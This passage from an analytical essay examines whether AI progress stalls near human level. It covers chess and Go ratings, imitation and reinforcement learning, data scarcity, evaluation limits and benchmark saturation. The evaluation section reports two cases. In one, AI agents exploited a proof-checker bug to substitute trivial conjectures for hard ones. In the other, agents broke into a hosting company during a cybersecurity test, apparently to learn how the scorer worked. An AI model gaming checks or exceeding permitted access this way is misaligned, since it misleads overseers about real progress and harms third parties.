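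Longer records look smoother. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes the rise from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011 as "strikingly linear", an average of roughly 37 points a year. Thompson and colleagues get almost the same average, 37.6, for 1957 to 2019. The Swedish figure before 2006 is higher, perhaps partly because home computers were catching up with the large machines that had run the best early programs. Our World in Data (2024) is hardly an independent check, because it also charts the Swedish ratings, with the leaders for 1985 to 2019 taken by hand from a video.

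All of these records have a serious weakness above the human level. As *Giraffe* points out, ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and there are too few official games between people and computers to link the two pools accurately. Thompson and colleagues use games against people up to 2006 and games between engines after that. The date when engines passed the human champion could therefore be off by some years, and the hundreds of rating points they have gained since come from beating other engines. Those gains make little difference against people, since by the Elo formula an engine rated 3200 would already score 86% against Carlsen at his peak, and one rated 3586 would score 98%.

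Draws also compress the scale near the top. An engine that wins one game in ten against its predecessor and draws the other nine scores 55%, which puts it only 35 points ahead. Friedel (2026) argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that chess is a draw with good enough play, so no player will ever get past about 4000. Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, gives no calculation for that number. One of his readers extrapolated the share of draws in computer games and put the ceiling nearer 3700. The near-standstill after 2020 could be an early sign of such a ceiling, though three years are too few to tell.

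Extra computing power raises a chess engine's rating less when the engine is already strong. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports games in which the engine Stockfish 8 played against itself with less and less computing time. Cutting its computation to an eighth lowered its rating by 62 points when it started at 3302, but by 538 points when it started at 2977, a little above the human record. The loss per step grew unevenly as the engine got weaker, with no obvious break at the human champion's level. The results are noisy, and another engine, Houdini 3, showed a different pattern.

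The record of progress after parity is shorter in Go. Within five months of the match against Ke, a version of AlphaGo that had learned only by playing itself beat the May version 89 to 11, which implies a gain of about 363 rating points. In image recognition, whether progress appears to have slowed on the way to human level depends on the measure. The best error rate fell by 6.5 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2012 and by 3.6 a year from 2012 to 2015, when it reached the trained annotator's level. As a proportion of the remaining errors, however, the annual decline rose from 26% to 34%. AI Impacts reports slower progress after 2015, but a program with a 4.5% error rate has little room to improve.

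None of these cases shows progress stopping because machines had matched the best people. Only chess has a long record from both before and after that point, and chess programs began to plateau well above the human level.

### Puzzles and olympiads

More recent crossings look far faster. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the visual puzzles on which Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of the average person. People averaged 60% on it. The best AI score rose from 3% in May 2025 to over 84% in February 2026, or about nine percentage points a month.

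Even so, it may not have passed the best people. The test's designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so a large enough group of people would together score 100%, and an average doesn't measure how well the top individuals do. The test also can't be used to tell whether progress slows far above the human level, because no score can exceed 100%.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, has a much more demanding human baseline. About half of the contestants win a medal. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. In 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, exactly enough for gold, which about a tenth of the contestants won. The best students still did better that year, and five got full marks.

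The gain from 2024 to 2025 was only one problem, but the conditions were stricter. In 2024, experts translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, the systems read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the students' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. Scores from different years don't measure a rate of progress well, because each olympiad has new problems that vary in difficulty.

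### Whether crossings have become shorter

These cases cover very different ranges of human ability, which makes the apparent sharp drop in times hard to interpret. In chess, machines took 49 years to go from the level of a novice to that of the best player in history. StarCraft took 21 years. In image recognition, machines took three years to go from the level of five untrained volunteers to that of one trained annotator. On ARC-AGI-2, they passed the average person within a year, but that range runs only from near zero to somewhere above the average.

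A list of completed crossings is also bound to favour short ones among recent tasks, because the longer ones are still under way. Suppose that half of all crossings always took 5 years and the other half took 40. All the crossings that began in 1960 would be complete by now, and their average would be 22.5 years. Of those that began in 1990, only the 5-year crossings would be complete. The average would appear to have fallen from 22.5 years to 5, although nothing had sped up.

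The tasks aren't a random sample either. Four of AI Impacts' five crossings are in games, which have clear rules and exact scores. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that researchers often test programs only against experts, so nobody knows when machines passed beginners or the average person. Slow cases are also easy to overlook. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts placed robots in the clumsy part of the human range for some kinds of object handling, and knew of nobody who expected them to reach normal human ability soon.

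Machines probably do now pass from ordinary to expert human ability faster than they used to in work with text and symbols. Computing power for AI grows much faster than it did for chess programs, and one general model can now improve at many tasks at once, whereas Rybka could only play chess. But a handful of tasks is too few to measure how much faster the passage has become. Researchers would have to choose a broad set of tasks in advance, set the ordinary and expert levels for each, and keep counting the years for tasks on which machines haven't yet reached expert level.

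## Whether learning from people holds AI at their level

The chess engines that overtook the world champion found their moves mainly by searching through sequences of moves, so they could play moves that no person would have chosen. But language models start by learning from human text, and this difference is the most serious gap in the forklift analogy. If learning from human text limits models to about the writers' ability, today's AI could stall near the human level.

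### What prediction training rewards

The prediction error that pretraining reduces is called the loss. It depends on the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next words. For a text of *T* words:

loss = −(1/*T*) × the sum, over all the words, of ln *P*(word | all the words before it)

Here *P* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. A word given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, a word given 0.01 adds 4.6, and a word given 1 adds nothing.

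The formula has no term for whether a statement is true. Suppose that 70% of people who write "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney", and that nothing earlier in the text shows which kind of writer this is. A model that assigns 70% and 30% to the two words has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns 99% to Canberra, because Canberra is the capital, and 1% to Sydney has an average loss of 1.39. Training therefore pushes the second model towards the first model's probabilities, including the higher probability of the wrong answer. If the first model writes by picking words at random according to its learned probabilities, it will name the wrong city 30% of the time.

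Zhang, Zhu and colleagues turn this argument into a proof in *Transcendence* (2024). They imagine several experts, each equally likely to answer any given question, and an ideal model with unlimited examples of their answers. The model's loss is smallest when it gives each answer as often as the experts do, so its score is the average of theirs. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 60. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the model can't outscore the best expert.

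The proof is sound, and its conclusion is more pessimistic than the usual claim that imitation leads to parity, because it puts the model below the best expert whenever the experts differ. But it applies only to a model that samples its answers from the learned probabilities, gets no further training, and learns from experts who write about every subject equally often, and real systems needn't meet any of these conditions.

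### Predicting people and being one

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what people write can take more than human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than producing it. He imagines a web page where each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write such a line by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. But to predict "89" after "8,633", a model has to factor the product, which is much harder. For primes with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT model to manage it either.

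More ordinary texts can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists may not have foreseen. A writer may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict with a limited amount of computation for each word. Even errors are harder to predict than to make. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia just writes it, while a good predictor has to work out from the rest of the text that this writer is likely to be wrong. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a character's mistakes without being as error-prone herself.

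The loss can therefore keep falling after a model is better than people at predicting text. Critics who commented on the essay mostly accepted this, but several objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". People also face tasks that nobody does perfectly, so being human has no obvious top score to compare with the loss. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that the training task leaves room for improvement beyond the human level.

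One critic also pointed out that knowing the lowest possible loss does little to predict the loss a particular system will reach. Training favours whatever lowers the loss most easily, and learning common phrases may help far more than learning to factor large numbers. A model could also become a superhuman predictor and still write like a person. If it accurately continues an average student's essay, the result is an average essay. Yudkowsky's reply shows that the training objective doesn't limit a model to the human level, but developers still need a way to get better answers from the model than the people in its data would have given.

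### Outvoting the teachers

One way an AI could outperform the people it learns from is to take a majority vote of their answers. Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single adviser. With 101 such advisers, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

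Voting works because different advisers make different mistakes. If all three learned the same errors from the same textbook, their majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as each adviser alone. Voting can even reduce accuracy: if three independent advisers are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

Lowering a setting called the sampling temperature can make a language model hold this kind of vote among the people it learned from, with no further training. The program usually raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The table shows the effect on three invented chess moves.

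| Temperature | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as its teachers did. Near zero, it almost always plays the move they played most often. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat its best teacher this way if always choosing the teachers' most common answer would beat that teacher.

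They tested this on chess, with a database of about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained small models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models received the moves and the result as text, but no rules, no picture of the board and no player ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against weak settings of the engine Stockfish. (Lichess has its own rating scale, so these numbers are not comparable with Carlsen's 2882.)

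At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was rated about 500 points above its best teachers, which corresponds to scoring roughly 95% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its teachers.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder. They blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of the blunders.

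Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data had too little variety. In positions that came up often, players' choices of move varied less as the rating cap rose. On this explanation, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, whereas a player rated 1500 lacks knowledge that one rated 2000 has. A vote among players who all lack the same knowledge won't supply it. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

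In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large collection of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts, and trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero.

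Real people often have the same misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tried experts who specialised. Lawyers write more about law than about cryptography, so text on a subject comes disproportionately from people who understand it. This violates the proof's assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model could reach high accuracy even when no expert knew more than a tenth of the facts.

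Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that none of the experts could answer on their own. For example, the model might have to say where a book's author was born when one expert knows who wrote the book and another knows where that author was born. A model that learns to combine facts can answer correctly even though no sentence in its data contains the answer. This goes beyond voting, but people still supplied every fact.

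These results show that an imitator can outperform the individuals it imitates. They give much less reason to expect it to outperform a large group, because people in a group can also combine what they know, as when a lawyer and a cryptographer talk to each other. Imitation could therefore produce a system that is broader and more reliable than any one person but less capable than a well-organised research field.

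### Learning without human games

A more radical alternative is to use no human examples. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that beat its predecessor 89 to 11 in 2017. According to DeepMind (2017), earlier versions first learned from thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals, while AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and played only against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, says that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it.

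In each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggested promising moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search program used both to look ahead, and usually chose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training adjusted the network to match the search's choices more closely and to better predict the final result of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, so the program was always learning from a player slightly better than itself.

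Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It played better than the self-taught network at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But the self-taught network, AlphaGo Zero, beat it within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

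The comparison shows that copying experts more accurately isn't the same as playing better, but it doesn't show that a program which starts with human games is stuck at the human level. AlphaGo Master used human data and still beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. On the rating scale that Silver and colleagues used for their programs, Master reached 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days of training. Any limit that learning from people placed on Master was therefore well above the human level.

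Less than two months after the announcement, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese board game. According to Zhang and colleagues, the resulting program, AlphaZero, far surpassed the Stockfish engine of the time. But board games are unusually well suited to this method because a computer can simulate them perfectly, every game has a clear result, and an opponent of equal strength is always available. Most uses of language have none of these features. Developers of language models have since applied reinforcement learning most widely where a program can check the answer, as it can for many problems in mathematics and software.

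### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

This training usually follows pretraining, so a language model that later succeeds at a task might have learned to do something new, as AlphaGo Zero did, or might only have learned to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. In the second case, pretraining would still set the limit.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with a measure called pass@k. The model attempts a problem *k* times, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, then:

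chance of solving the problem = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A large *k* therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

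An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen at once.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better at problem A, and it has lost the rare line of reasoning that solved problem B.

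A model given hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. They also found that, on two harder problems, the original model was already fairly likely to produce the trained model's answers. Distillation, which means training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, did increase the range of problems the small model could solve.

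The way the training works helps to explain these results. In a popular method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and every attempt receives a score:

score = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one attempt in eight is correct, it scores about +2.65 and the other seven score about −0.38, so training makes the successful reasoning more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this among the method's fundamental limitations, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the lack of rewards is particularly severe when the subject or the style of reasoning is new to the model. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would get a useful signal from only about one group of eight in 1,250. What people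 wrote would then indirectly determine which problems the model could learn to solve.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if it includes a curriculum, which introduces problems in a planned order, typically from easy to hard. A model that at first solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts might solve it once in 20 after practising on easier ones, which is often enough for ordinary training to work. A series of such steps could take the model far beyond where it started, much as happened with AlphaGo Zero.

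It's also unclear where "bringing out" an ability ends and adding one begins. Yue and colleagues concede that random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. They chose realistic numbers of attempts to avoid this, but the same problem arises with long tasks. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 200-step task about once in 1.4 billion attempts, so in practice it can't do the task even though it can do every step. If training raises its reliability to 99% a step, it succeeds more than 13% of the time.

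Yue and colleagues make a good case that the training methods they tested mostly improved reliability. Their models were small by the standards of 2026, and they left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. Even if more training wouldn't help, the limit they found is what the original model can do in hundreds of attempts, which need not be the human level. A model that has averaged out the mistakes of the people it learned from, or combined what they knew, can be better than any one of them before reinforcement learning starts.

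### Running out of human text

If pretraining does set the limit, progress depends on getting more or better text. Genewein and colleagues report that models are growing faster than the supply of new text they can usefully learn from, and that by one estimate suitable text could run out within this decade. Exponential growth uses up even a large reserve quickly. If each generation of models needed twice as much text as the last, and the world had ten times as much as today's models use, the supply would last little more than three generations.

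A shortage of text would slow progress at whatever level AI had reached by then, so it might coincide with human parity only by accident. But the supply of examples does depend on human ability. Very few people can write a proof at the frontier of mathematics, and no proofs exist by anyone much better than the best mathematician. An AI that learned by imitation would therefore run out of examples to improve from at about the level of the best people.

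Developers can train on the same text several times, but a model that sees it too often starts to overfit, which means it memorises the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that repeated data causes more overfitting in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Many of the largest language models have this design because it saves computing power, but it also makes scarce text harder to reuse.

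Another substitute is text that models write themselves, but each generation of models copies the previous one imperfectly. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words of human text, a sample of 10,000 words has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the word never learns it, and neither does any later model that learns only from that model's output. Rare facts and unusual ways of reasoning can disappear in the same way.

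*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) measured this decline over successive generations of models. When each generation learned only from the previous one's output, the models got steadily worse at predicting human text, and by the sixth generation their coverage of rare words had fallen to 4% of its starting value. With 30% fresh data in every generation, coverage settled at 41%. The paper also found that a small language model with earlier pretraining lost knowledge more slowly than a calculation from word frequencies predicted. It confirmed earlier findings that keeping the old data alongside the new prevents collapse, and that preferring the likeliest outputs speeds up the loss of variety. The latter is a reason not to rely on low temperatures generation after generation. Voting among teachers works only while they differ, and a model trained on the winning answers would contribute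 less variety to later votes.

Generated text is more promising as training data when something improves or checks it before the next model learns from it. If a model solves a mathematical problem in 5% of its attempts, 100 attempts will yield about five correct solutions, and training the next model on only those gives it better examples than the first model usually produced. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero's training, in which the network learned from a search that improved on its choices. They also expect data from simulations and from systems that act in an environment, since developers can produce more of both with more computing power. Where no program can check the results, training may have to rely on human judges, whose ability could become the next limit.

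Genewein and colleagues conclude that data may slow AI down but needn't stop it. This is plausible for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It's less certain for subjects such as history or management, where a model could generate any amount of text without learning whether it was right.

### The abstraction barrier

Even with unlimited text, AI might be limited by the concepts people had when they wrote it. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of Genewein's, proposed the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones, however skilfully they combine the old ones. He argues that computation alone can't discover basic concepts, and that discovering them takes an agent that experiences the world and turns what it experiences into symbols.

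Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis by imagining a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Isaac Newton. The model would know nothing of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, let alone to quantum mechanics. On this view, AI has improved so quickly on tests because it has been mastering knowledge that people had already put into words, and its progress up to the human level is a poor guide to its progress beyond that level.

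The thought experiment sets a very high bar. No person in 1680 could have reached general relativity either, and scientists took more than two centuries to get there after Newton's *Principia* of 1687. A fairer test is whether the model could take the next step. Johannes Kepler had already found that the square of a planet's orbital period *T* is proportional to the cube of its distance *r* from the Sun, and Christiaan Huygens had found that an object moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre in proportion to *r*/*T*². Replacing *T*² with *r*³ gives an acceleration proportional to 1/*r*², which is how gravity weakens with distance. Edmond Halley took this step before the *Principia* appeared. It only combines existing ideas, so a good language model might well take it too. Newton's further idea, that the same force pulls on the planets and on a falling apple, is closer to what such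 a model couldn't produce if the hypothesis is right.

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* suggests a reason to doubt the barrier. He argues that if a language model is a predictor of the next word, then a person, described at the same level, is a predictor of the next sensation. If he is right, learning by prediction doesn't by itself prevent new concepts, because people learn that way too and have invented many. But Lerchner's hypothesis depends on a difference in what the two predict. People predict what they see and feel, while a language model mostly predicts descriptions that someone has already put into words.

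AlphaGo Zero provides some evidence on what happens without those descriptions. Starting from positions of black and white stones and the rules of the game, it rediscovered much of what human players know, including the ideas of influence and territory. It also found standard sequences of corner moves that professionals use, and later came to favor variations that were new to them. A program can therefore develop useful abstractions that nobody gave it. However, people had already reduced the board to a few symbols, and the rules specified exactly which moves were possible, whereas a scientist has to decide what the basic objects are.

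Mathematics also needs no laboratory, and AI has made discoveries there. Genewein and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, systems in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test selects the best ones for further improvement. These systems have produced new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms, and AI systems have more recently proved results that had been open problems. These results show that AI can do more than repeat its training data. They are weaker evidence that it can form new concepts, because a proof can settle an old question by combining known ideas in an unexpected way. Mathematicians usually recognise an important concept by its usefulness for problems other than the one that prompted it, as happened with the derivative. It will take time to see whether any of AI's ideas prove useful in this way.

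Genewein and colleagues also note that the barrier might limit each AI system without limiting large groups of them, and that systems that learn by acting in the world might get past it. Any concepts these systems formed about the physical world would need testing. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to test its prediction of how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Physicists predicted the Higgs particle in 1964 and detected it in 2012.

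Waiting for such tests could slow AI down near the human level. Below that level, a system can learn from experiments that people have already done and written up. To go further in physics or biology, it needs new experiments, which take as long for a machine as for a person. If a research project takes one month of thinking and eleven months of experiments, even instantaneous thinking would shorten it by only a twelfth. A better thinker could save more time by choosing experiments well, running many at once, or working out which ones are unnecessary.

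## Judging and measuring work better than people's own

An experiment can show that a machine's idea is right even if no person could have thought of it. But people are the main judges of much other work, such as legal advice or a plan for a company, and they may be unable to tell excellent work from even better work. AI progress could therefore seem to stop near the human level for two reasons, which would look the same on a chart of test scores. Systems might stop improving because their training no longer gives them a reliable signal about which attempts are better (a real plateau), or they might keep improving after the tests can no longer measure it (an apparent plateau).

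### The evaluation problem

The "evaluation problem" is Genewein and colleagues' term for the difficulty of scoring general ability quickly and reliably once it exceeds that of the people who set the tests. Speed matters because training uses many scores. If a specialist needed an hour to judge each attempt and worked 2,000 hours a year, a training run with a million attempts would occupy 500 specialists for a year. Genewein and colleagues see a serious possibility that a shortage of good evaluations will soon slow AI progress.

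Systems may run out of tasks that are hard enough. When training scores each attempt against its group's average, a model learns as little when every attempt succeeds as when every attempt fails. Developers therefore need harder and harder tasks, and above the human level there may be no one who knows the answers.

Systems can also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a hard conjecture for a trivial one. Other agents learned of the trick and used it on other unsolved problems. Anyone counting accepted proofs would have counted these as progress, even though the original conjectures remained unproved.

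Genewein and colleagues doubt that such cases are isolated accidents. People who write scoring software mostly plan for behaviour they expect, but a large group of agents with plenty of computing power will try unexpected things. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, concluded in its August investigation that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the test's scorer worked.

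### Checkable answers and human opinions

A judge can be much weaker than the system it judges if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Someone who could never factor a 20-digit number can still multiply two proposed factors and see whether the product is right. In a formal proof, a person or an AI writes out every step in a programming language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. This checking requires no mathematical talent, and it is as reliable for a proof beyond any person's ability as for a school exercise.

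| Task | Source of the score | Main weakness above the human level |
|---|---|---|
| Board game | The result | A win shows only that the opponent was weaker |
| Formal proof | A proof checker | The formal statement may differ from the original question |
| Computer program | Automatic tests | A faulty program passes if the tests miss the fault |
| Forecast | The event itself | The score comes late and depends partly on chance |
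| Advice, essay or plan | Human opinion | People may prefer what looks right |

To train a model to give good advice, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a second model to predict these preferences and use its predictions as rewards. Suppose that a judge's rating of an answer is the sum of its true quality and the judge's error, and that both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. Let *q* be the standard deviation of quality and *e* that of the errors. If an answer's rating is above average, then on average:

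share of the advantage that is real = *q*² / (*q*² + *e*²)

If the judge's errors vary as much as quality does, half of the apparent advantage is real. If they vary three times as much, only a tenth is.

A person can easily see differences in quality among beginners' essays because they are large, but when all the essays come from systems that write better than he does, the remaining differences may be too subtle for him. His errors are still as large as ever, so he then mostly rewards whatever makes an essay look good, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with his own opinions. Adding more judges helps if their errors are random, but not if they share the same weaknesses, which a system can learn to exploit in training.

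The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give indirect evidence that this happens. The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy, so an AI trained to persuade those participants would have gained more by adding claims than by checking them.

People can often recognise better work than they can produce, as most readers of novels do, so human judges don't limit a system to exactly their own ability. Progress would more likely fade somewhat above the judges' level, and developers could raise that level by hiring experts. If the reliance on human judges were the main obstacle, AI would keep improving at mathematics and programming but barely improve at advice or management, so its abilities would become more uneven.

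### Proposed remedies

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could create the tests, either by having systems compete against one another or by having one set problems for another. SuperARC, a recent puzzle test, generates tasks at chosen levels of complexity, based on the length of the shortest program that describes them (the *K* in Legg and Hutter's formula). Its designers can therefore always make harder ones. But Genewein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to choose a finite, practical set of tests that would measure general ability above the human level, rather than skill at separate tasks.

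Developers could instead set open-ended goals, such as scientific discovery. Success at these is hard to fake and has no obvious upper limit, but it is rare. A system that gets one useful score a month learns slowly, and luck plays a large part in what it learns.

AI can also help human judges. A person who can't follow a 200-page argument may be able to check an AI reviewer's claim that one step on page 40 is wrong. This works only if the reviewer notices the mistake and reports it. In the simulated conference, several agents objected to the cheating without being told to. They pointed it out to the others, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers believe these agents could have contained the cheating if they had had the power to penalise it. Genewein and colleagues add that AI referees would need protection against collusion and against talking one another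 into errors. The agents' objections are encouraging, but replacing a conjecture with a trivial one is blatant cheating, and a subtle flaw in medical or business advice would be much harder to spot.

The best evidence for any remedy comes from mathematics, where AI now translates ordinary proofs into formal ones that a program can check. In May 2026, Meta researchers claimed to have translated 26 textbooks this way, but the result was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation*. In early September, a group of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that the translation was sound. By November, Anthropic's researchers said the same job took 30 hours. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands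 of pages and which no single person had fully understood. It reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

Human referees had missed those errors, so in this respect machine checking is already better than human judgement. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and decide whether the result matters. There is also no equivalent of Lean for most advice, management or politics.

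### Tests that run out of room

A few mistakes in an answer key can alone make progress appear to plateau. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%. Assuming that neither system happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, a system that is right 90% of the time scores about 85.5%, and one that is right 99% of the time scores about 94%. The second system makes a tenth as many mistakes as the first, but its lost marks fall only from 14.5% to 6%. A score well above 95% would be a warning, because a system could get it only by repeating the key's mistakes, perhaps after seeing the key in training.

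Such mistakes are common in real tests. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can repair faults in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had automatic tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

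FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how quickly a test can become too easy to measure further progress. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a model from later that year, solved six of the 48 problems used for scoring, or 13%. It also solved six in a second run, though not all the same ones.

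In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and the main scores use only the private ones, according to systems-analysis.ru. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. A model ten times as good as Astra could hardly score higher, so a plot of Tier 4 results alone would show progress stopping in September 2026. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original scoring problems and their solutions, though Epoch withheld the other 20.

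METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum score. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. An estimated horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours (two working days) or more, but warned that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above that length.

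METR can estimate a system's time horizon only if the system fails enough of the test's tasks. If a test contained only ten tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky success would raise the success rate on them by 10 percentage points. METR could add longer tasks, but timing 20 people on a month-long project would mean paying for 20 months of skilled work. Human working time is also an awkward unit above the human level. A problem that nobody has solved has no human working time, so even a very long time horizon would show only that a system could do what people can do.

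ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%, and by late July the best score was 30%. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. These two results for one model on one day differ by 37 points, which is more than the best comparable score rose from July to September.

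The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Either figure can be useful, depending on whether we want to measure the model or the best product someone can build with it. But if researchers compared an old model in good software with a new one in standard software, they could mistake the effect of the software for a slowdown in AI progress.

Like ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 has a maximum score of 100%. Scores on any test made of questions that people can answer will flatten near the human level even if AI ability keeps improving, so this flattening is very weak evidence of a real plateau.

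### What could measure progress above people

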